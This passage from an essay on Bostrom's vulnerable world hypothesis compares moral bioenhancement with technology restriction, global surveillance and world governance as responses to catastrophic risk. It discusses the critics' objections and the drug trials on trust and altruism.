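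The philosopher Nicholas Agar worries that moral enhancement would be unbalanced. Moral judgement draws on several capacities, and strengthening one far more than the others could make it worse. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, a review of work on a different technique, warns that more empathy may improve behaviour towards one's own group while making retaliation against outsiders harsher. In a "safe first strike" standoff, that could be disastrous. Persson and Savulescu partly answer Agar's worry by proposing to strengthen the sense of justice together with altruism, and they point out that cognitive enhancement carries risks too. But nobody has shown that any treatment can strengthen altruism and the sense of justice in the right proportion.

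### Refusers and volunteers

Glannon (2018), in *Moral Enhancement as a Collective Action Problem*, asks how a program could reach enough people. The drugs would have to affect most people's brains in much the same way. Many healthy volunteers would first have to take part in trials, perhaps at unreasonable risk. Then a majority of the population would have to cooperate, and the program would fail if enough people opted out. Compulsion would deal with those who refused, but it would restrict individual freedom. Some critics add that it would require the kind of intrusive social control that moral enhancement was supposed to make unnecessary.

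Gibson offers a way to avoid compulsion, based on an analogy with vaccination, which can protect unvaccinated people once enough others are immune. If immoral behaviour spreads from person to person as infections do, voluntary enhancement of enough people might also reduce it among those who aren't enhanced. This is plausible for habits that depend on what others do, such as tax evasion or littering, and perhaps for the recruitment of extremists, but much less plausible for someone who acts alone on a private delusion.

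In the Type-1 case, converting 99 in every 100 potential attackers would only about halve the risk, on the logarithmic reconstruction. A perfect drug taken by 99 per cent of humanity would probably reduce the risk by less, because those who refused it would tend to be more dangerous than average.

Rakić and Ćirković still defend voluntary enhancement, as an alternative to both human extinction and a totalitarian state that prevents extinction by controlling everyone. In their view, freedom is essential to being human, so a state that imposed moral enhancement would already inflict some existential harm, and survival is not worth every sacrifice. They want enhancement to encourage long-term thinking and respect for other people's liberty. Persson and Savulescu had already answered a similar argument by Rakić, saying that nobody has unlimited freedom and that some limits we never chose, such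 as disgust at eating faeces, do us good. Rakić and Ćirković may well be right about the value of freedom, but they do not explain why the few people who most need the treatment would volunteer for it.

Buchanan and Powell think moral bioenhancement is unpromising because human morality is flexible enough to improve by ordinary means, as the abolition of slavery showed. Fabiano replies that abolition was slow and took a civil war in the United States, and that the cooperation needed against extreme risks goes well beyond anything evolution prepared us for. He would pursue both approaches, since neither is certain to work. He observes that relying on enhancement alone means assuming everyone will take the pills, and relying on traditional progress alone means assuming every society with dangerous technology will be a liberal democracy. Combining the two is a sensible way to spread research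 effort, but near-universal success is still needed if one state or person can cause a catastrophe.

### What drugs have done to moral behaviour

Philosophers have suggested several drugs as moral enhancers, including oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, and antidepressants that raise levels of the neurotransmitter serotonin. The most famous result comes from *Oxytocin Increases Trust in Humans* (Kosfeld and colleagues, 2005). Participants could send money to a stranger, who received three times the amount and could keep it all. Of 29 people who had inhaled oxytocin, 13 sent the maximum, compared with 6 of 29 who had inhaled a placebo, and the average transfer was 17 per cent higher. But when Declerck and colleagues (2020), who included one of the original researchers, repeated the experiment with 677 people, they found no effect on trust under the original conditions.

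Crockett and colleagues (2015) studied how much money people would give up to prevent pain. They gave 89 healthy adults either citalopram, which raises serotonin, or a placebo, and gave another 86 either levodopa, which raises dopamine, or a placebo. Participants then traded money against electric shocks to themselves or to an anonymous stranger. Those on a placebo gave up about 35 pence per shock to spare themselves and 44 pence to spare the stranger. Citalopram raised these amounts to about 60 and 73 pence. People on levodopa did not give up more for the stranger than for themselves.

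Citalopram's effect on how people treated strangers was large for a single dose, an increase of about two thirds. If it carried over to Bostrom's income example, it would raise the gain needed to tempt people from 1 per cent to about 1.7 per cent, and the share of scenarios averted from 33 to 41 per cent. That assumption is very generous, because sparing one stranger an electric shock in a laboratory is quite unlike giving up income every year to prevent a harm that billions of people cause together. An earlier experiment by Crockett's group also found that citalopram made people less likely to reject unfair offers when doing so would have cost both players money. Reluctance to hurt others can thus weaken the willingness to punish unfairness, on which cooperation often depends.

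None of this shows that a drug could remove rare and extreme motives. A group of 677 randomly chosen people has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of including anyone from a one-in-a-million residual, so experiments of this size measure only the effects on ordinary people.

A shift in the average could in principle shrink the extremes considerably. Suppose the willingness to commit mass murder follows a bell curve and the residual is its most extreme millionth. Moving everyone by a fifth of a standard deviation, which psychologists conventionally call a small effect, would cut the residual from 8,000 people to about 2,900. On the logarithmic reconstruction, the risk of devastation would then fall by about 11 per cent. Leaving only one such person in the world would require a permanent shift of about 1.6 standard deviations in everyone. Extreme motives may also not lie on such a curve. A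 person who wants to avenge the suffering of his own people may have plenty of empathy, and a person with a delusion may believe that destroying a city will save the world.

Kudlek (2022), in *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement*, found the philosophical debate extremely polarized, with no consensus on any relevant aspect of the subject.

### How slightly kinder people might support stronger institutions

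Bostrom suggests in a note that if many people became slightly more benevolent, society might move into a more cooperative equilibrium that supported stronger governance, even if the shift was too small to avert catastrophe by changing individual choices. He refers to Persson and Savulescu, but does not estimate the size of the effect.

His income example suggests how a small increase in concern for others might help. Someone who would forgo 2 per cent of their income, but no more, to avoid contributing to a disaster will still take a gain of 10 per cent, because one person's restraint prevents almost none of the harm. The same person might vote for a law that makes everybody forgo the 10 per cent, since the law would prevent the disaster. If a little more concern for others raised support for such a law from 48 to 52 per cent, the law could pass. A treaty would also require some concern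 for people abroad, so it would matter whether the extra concern extended to them.

The same might be true of "easy nukes" or an engineered pathogen. Slightly kinder voters might be more willing to pay for inspections of laboratories abroad and to accept them at home, although their kindness would not itself stop an attacker.

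## Restricting technology, surveillance and global governance: do the alternatives do better?

Inspections like these belong to preventive policing and global governance, the two responses Bostrom emphasizes most. He thinks restricting technology, like changing motives, can help but cannot protect civilization by itself. Critics have found faults in all three alternatives, some of them similar to those he finds in preference modification.

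### Slowing dangerous research

Bostrom rejects a general halt to technological development. Because he counts ideas and institutions as technology, a halt would mean ending almost all inventive activity everywhere, which he considers unrealistic. Even if people managed it, he thinks the permanent stagnation that followed would itself be an existential catastrophe. But he does favour giving up particular lines of research, such as laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium that could let states make weapons material in smaller plants with less energy. He doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power would make up for that risk.

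More broadly, Bostrom recommends differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks. This can help even if every possible technology will arrive eventually, because the defence could arrive before the weapon. Even a month's delay could matter if a technology carries a risk every month until defences are ready. Researchers sometimes say that somebody else will make a discovery if they don't, but Bostrom replies that their work would be a waste of effort if it made no difference to the timing.

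This approach gains time, but it does not solve the problem where defence remains much harder than attack. It also depends on people's motives. Bostrom addresses it to researchers, funders and legislators who care altruistically about the long term, but a single team that doesn't care can publish what the others have held back.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, does not want safety to depend on altruism alone. Markets supply too little safety because people benefit from it whether or not they pay. One standard remedy is to tax technologies that harm third parties, and he raises the idea of an "AI danger tax" like a carbon tax. He sees the larger task as aligning markets and liberal institutions with differential technological development, and admits that he struggles with how to do it. A carbon tax is relatively simple because officials can measure emissions.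 To tax research that might produce a black ball, they would have to set the rate before any damage occurred, by guessing where the research might lead.

Ćirković thinks people could make much better guesses. He objects that Bostrom treats invention as essentially random and waits for dangerous technologies to appear before regulating them. He wants researchers to map which technologies lead to which, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, and identify the dangerous branches in advance. He compares this to how a car mechanic can find a fault without a precise description of tens of thousands of parts, because he knows how groups of parts work together. He answers the objection that technology is too complex to map by saying that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible. Orville Wright, for example, said that no aircraft would ever fly from New York to Paris.

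Wright's mistake also weakens this reply, because it shows how badly experts can predict technology. And the mechanic learned his trade on cars that already existed. Publishing an accurate map would also be dangerous. Nielsen gives the example of Ted Taylor, a weapons designer who remarked in a book that anyone with the plutonium could easily make a crude nuclear bomb. A physicist who read this then worked out a design. Partial maps still seem worthwhile, particularly in biology, where researchers already have some idea of which work is dangerous.

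In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Maxwell Tabarrok doubts that governments would steer research well even if they had such a map. He argues that a ban on laser enrichment would stop companies from using it to fuel power stations but would not stop North Korea. He would prefer rapid progress on many fronts, so that antidotes such as vaccines arrive sooner. If a pathogen would arrive in year 10 and its vaccine in year 20, doubling the pace of all research would move them to years 5 and 10, halving the time without a vaccine. But an attacker needs to release a pathogen only once, while a vaccine has to be made for and given to billions of people, which faster research would not necessarily speed up. The argument also depends on every black ball having an antidote, and Bostrom suggests that nuclear weapons may not have one.

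### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what worldwide surveillance might look like. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which guards could watch any inmate at any time.

In Bostrom's scenario, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, a deliberately Orwellian name. Its cameras and microphones continuously upload encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and surroundings. When something looks suspicious, the software passes the feed to a human "freedom officer", who can question the wearer through the device or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may remove the tag only where other sensors cover them. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until investigators need them. Other people and other software monitor the officers.

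Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about 140 dollars per person a year, the world could monitor everybody for less than 1 per cent of its GDP, or about 1.1 trillion dollars for eight billion people. The 140 dollars illustrates an affordable price and is not an estimate of the actual cost. He thinks the system might even save money by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

False alarms could be a bigger obstacle than money. If the software and the officers together mistook only one innocent person in 10,000 for a plotter each year, they would make 800,000 mistakes annually, or 100 for every member of a residual of 8,000. Bostrom thinks that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter, but few people would accept such an error rate before any attack.

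Bostrom expects a surveillance system to take many years to build, but the warning that it is needed could come only hours or days before a disaster, for instance if a blogger explained how to turn a new laboratory result into a weapon. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would be risky even if nobody intended to turn the key. Despots could use the system to protect themselves from rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to impose its views. People who knew that everything they said was recorded might become bland and conformist.

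As a safeguard, he suggests that the system should need permission from several independent parties to operate, and that officials should see only the information they legitimately need. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one from being started in a crisis.

### Objections to universal surveillance

In *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, Brewer (2022) starts from the best case, a highly effective worldwide surveillance system with well-meaning operators and democratic consent. She argues that even this system would restrict free thought, because people often develop unconventional ideas in private. It might also make people complacent about other defences, and she would rather have several overlapping ones. The dangers grow if the operators are not well-meaning, and people who wanted to do harm would try to get jobs in the surveillance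 administration, much as they might apply to a laboratory that holds dangerous pathogens. Brewer also doubts that people would consent, since each would give up a great deal for a small personal benefit. She describes her conclusions as quick thoughts and is not very confident in them.

Tabarrok argues that a global surveillance state would probably increase the risk of catastrophe. To control technology everywhere, it would have to stay in power, which would give it reasons to crush dissent, hold back economic changes that might strengthen its rivals, and develop the weapons it denied to everyone else. He points out that governments caused many of the deadliest events in history within their own borders. This history is a serious warning, but it does not show that every form of strong surveillance must end the same way.

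In a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) criticizes Bostrom for saying almost nothing about the downsides of stronger governance on the grounds that they are already well known. Hanson argues that scholars who look for unnoticed benefits should look for unnoticed downsides too. He also worries that extreme cases make bad policy, as lawyers say they make bad law, and that people can cite unlikely disasters to argue for less governance as easily as for more.

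Hanson also had not seen data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who compared the lethality of weapons with their cost and found no strong trend. This is a good answer to the claim that the world is already growing more vulnerable. It is weaker evidence about black balls, because a discovery like "easy nukes" would show up in the data only after somebody had made it.

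Some critics treat Bostrom's conditional analysis as a recommendation, and correcting this answers some objections. Tabarrok, for example, says that cheap vaccines or protective equipment could deal with an engineered pathogen. If they could do so in time, the pathogen would not be a Type-1 vulnerability. But Tabarrok's main objection still stands, because it concerns what would happen if the hypothesis were true. If a surveillance state would cause more catastrophes than it prevented, there would be no reason to build one even in a vulnerable world.

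### Surveillance that protects liberty

Nielsen calls Bostrom's solution extreme and suspects there are other ways out, but he asks whether better design could remove most of its danger. His "provably beneficial surveillance" would guarantee liberties at least as good as today's while detecting and suppressing catastrophic threats. By "provably" he means very strong guarantees, using mathematical proof where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere. Existing surveillance agencies mostly have little outside oversight and no effective competition, and they rarely divide the work among parties with different motives. Nielsen finds this encouraging because it means people have hardly tried the obvious improvements.

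He also observes that companies like Apple seem to have done relatively little harm, even though Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about the typical citizen. But he notes that Apple does not have power of life and death over him. A system that sends police to stop people would need some of that power.

*The future of surveillance* (Garfinkel, 2018) explores ways to increase the benefits of surveillance without increasing its drawbacks. Brewer gives the examples of airport scanners, which save most passengers from being searched by hand, and a cryptographic method that lets police find the phone numbers present near several crime scenes without seeing anybody else's. Both work because investigators know what they are looking for. A system meant to catch the misuse of an unknown invention would have to interpret almost everything people do, so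 it would be much harder to limit what its operators learned.

### Governing states

Policing citizens would not prevent a "safe first strike", because the danger in that case comes from governments. Bostrom thinks stronger domestic control could make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their people. Surveillance might help by making arms treaties easier to verify, but he finds it at least as plausible that its overall effect would be harmful.

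He writes that with effective global governance the solution "becomes trivial", because the authority forbids states to use the technology destructively. In the nuclear case, it would order them to dismantle their weapons and would inspect them as intrusively as necessary, or it could keep its own arsenal in case somebody cheated. It could also force every country to cut dangerous emissions, or to police its population against a pathogen that could kill billions from a single release. One country that refused, even out of respect for privacy, could leave everyone else exposed.

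But the main difficulty is making governance effective. In Bostrom's own example, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real threat, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament, while the world spent well over 10 trillion dollars on nuclear arms. The Montreal Protocol, which dealt with ozone depletion, shows that states can sometimes cooperate. Bostrom still thinks it unwise to wait for a danger to appear, because negotiations can take decades. He notes that one dominant superpower could also provide the governance the hypothesis calls for by imposing its will on everyone else. That would be quicker, but the rest of the world would have little protection if the superpower abused its position.

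Any world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or a special interest captured it, Bostrom warns, political progress might end, because the regime might never let anyone try an alternative that could be better. Tabarrok adds that states often fail to solve problems they could solve alone. Many subsidize fossil fuels, for example, even though this harms their own citizens. He also notes that some of the deadliest wars in history were civil wars, which could still happen under a world state.

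A related debate in the journal *Global Policy* concerns "existential security". *Existential Security* (Sears, 2020) proposed a framework for security policy centred on humanity's survival. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, call this one of the first efforts to think systematically about security and existential risk, but ask in their subtitle whether it means "Safeguarding humanity or globalising power?" The same question applies to Bostrom's remedies, since anyone with authority to decide what threatens humanity would gain power over everybody else. Ćirković thinks Hobson and Corry misunderstand Bostrom, whose measures increase the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the threat. But the public might be unable to check how large the threat was, since Bostrom says governments may have to withhold details of a vulnerability that would be dangerous to publish.

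David Manheim's fragile world hypothesis (2020) places the danger in the complexity and fragility of the systems on which civilization depends. If these systems can fail without any malicious act, police would have no attacker to intercept. A world authority on which everything depended might add to the fragility. Making people more benevolent would also do little to prevent such a failure.

### Applying one standard

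Bostrom's main objection to changing motives in the Type-1 case is that it would have to succeed almost completely, but so would policing. If attacks are independent, intercepting 99 per cent of them lowers the expected number of successes by the same amount as removing 99 per cent of the attackers. The table assumes that each of 8,000 people would otherwise carry out one successful attack.

| Share of attacks prevented, by either means | Expected successful attacks | Chance of at least one |
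|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80 | almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 8 | 99.97% |
| 99.99% | 0.8 | 55% |
| 99.999% | 0.08 | 8% |

Bostrom's logarithmic assumption about the number of attackers applies to both preference modification and policing. If halving the number of would-be attackers removed only 5 or 10 per cent of the risk, police who caught half of them would do no better. The two effects multiply, however. If changed motives removed 90 per cent of attackers and police caught 90 per cent of the rest, only 1 per cent of the original number would succeed, provided that the remaining attackers were no harder to catch than the others. The calculation would also fail if a single flaw disabled the whole surveillance system, and a patient attacker might search for such a flaw.

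Bostrom seems to hold the responses to different standards. He asks what "extremely effective" policing and "effective" governance would achieve if they existed, but he asks mainly how far people could realistically change motives, mentioning worldwide re-engineering of human nature only as an extreme exception. He acknowledges saying little about the difficulties of policing and governance, but the comparison is still uneven. Brewer argues that surveillance could not reduce the risk to zero either, so it is only fair to accept a small remaining risk from changed values as well. She adds that she doesn't really know how anyone could change values.

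Some of the difference is justified, because nobody can observe what people want the way police can observe what they do. Officials could test a surveillance system by having agents pose as attackers, then count how many got through and fix the gaps. They have no comparable way to check whether a whole population has lost the wish to destroy.

How much this helps depends on the technology. Bostrom says that interception depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether they look different from innocent behaviour. An attacker who needed only glass, metal and a battery might finish before an officer looked at the video. Changed motives would protect against quick and invisible attacks as well as slow ones, and would work even if nobody had foreseen the technology.

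Once a standby policing system exists, officials could bring it into full use within hours, whereas education or moral enhancement could take a generation. Policing is also more feasible, because cameras and software that interprets video already exist, while nobody has a reliable way to remove the wish to kill. The case for global governance is weaker. Bostrom sees a much faster and more robust trend towards surveillance than towards effective global governance. Persuading two hostile states to trust each other would be hard, but it may be no harder than persuading every state to obey a common authority.

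Surveillance and world government could be hard to reverse, which counts against them. Bostrom quotes a warning by the writer Julian Sanchez that a surveillance system, once established, would be difficult to dismantle and too powerful in the wrong hands. Ways of changing motives vary more in how easily they can be reversed. A later government can replace a school curriculum, but heritable genetic changes might be very hard to undo. A regime that could impose drugs on its citizens might also use them to make people obedient instead of kind.

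Policing also depends on the motives of the people in charge. A surveillance system offers little protection against a ruler who controls it, or against an officer who secretly sympathizes with the attackers. The people in these positions would be identifiable and few compared with the whole population, so they are the kind of group in which Bostrom thinks screening, or a change of motives, could make a real difference.
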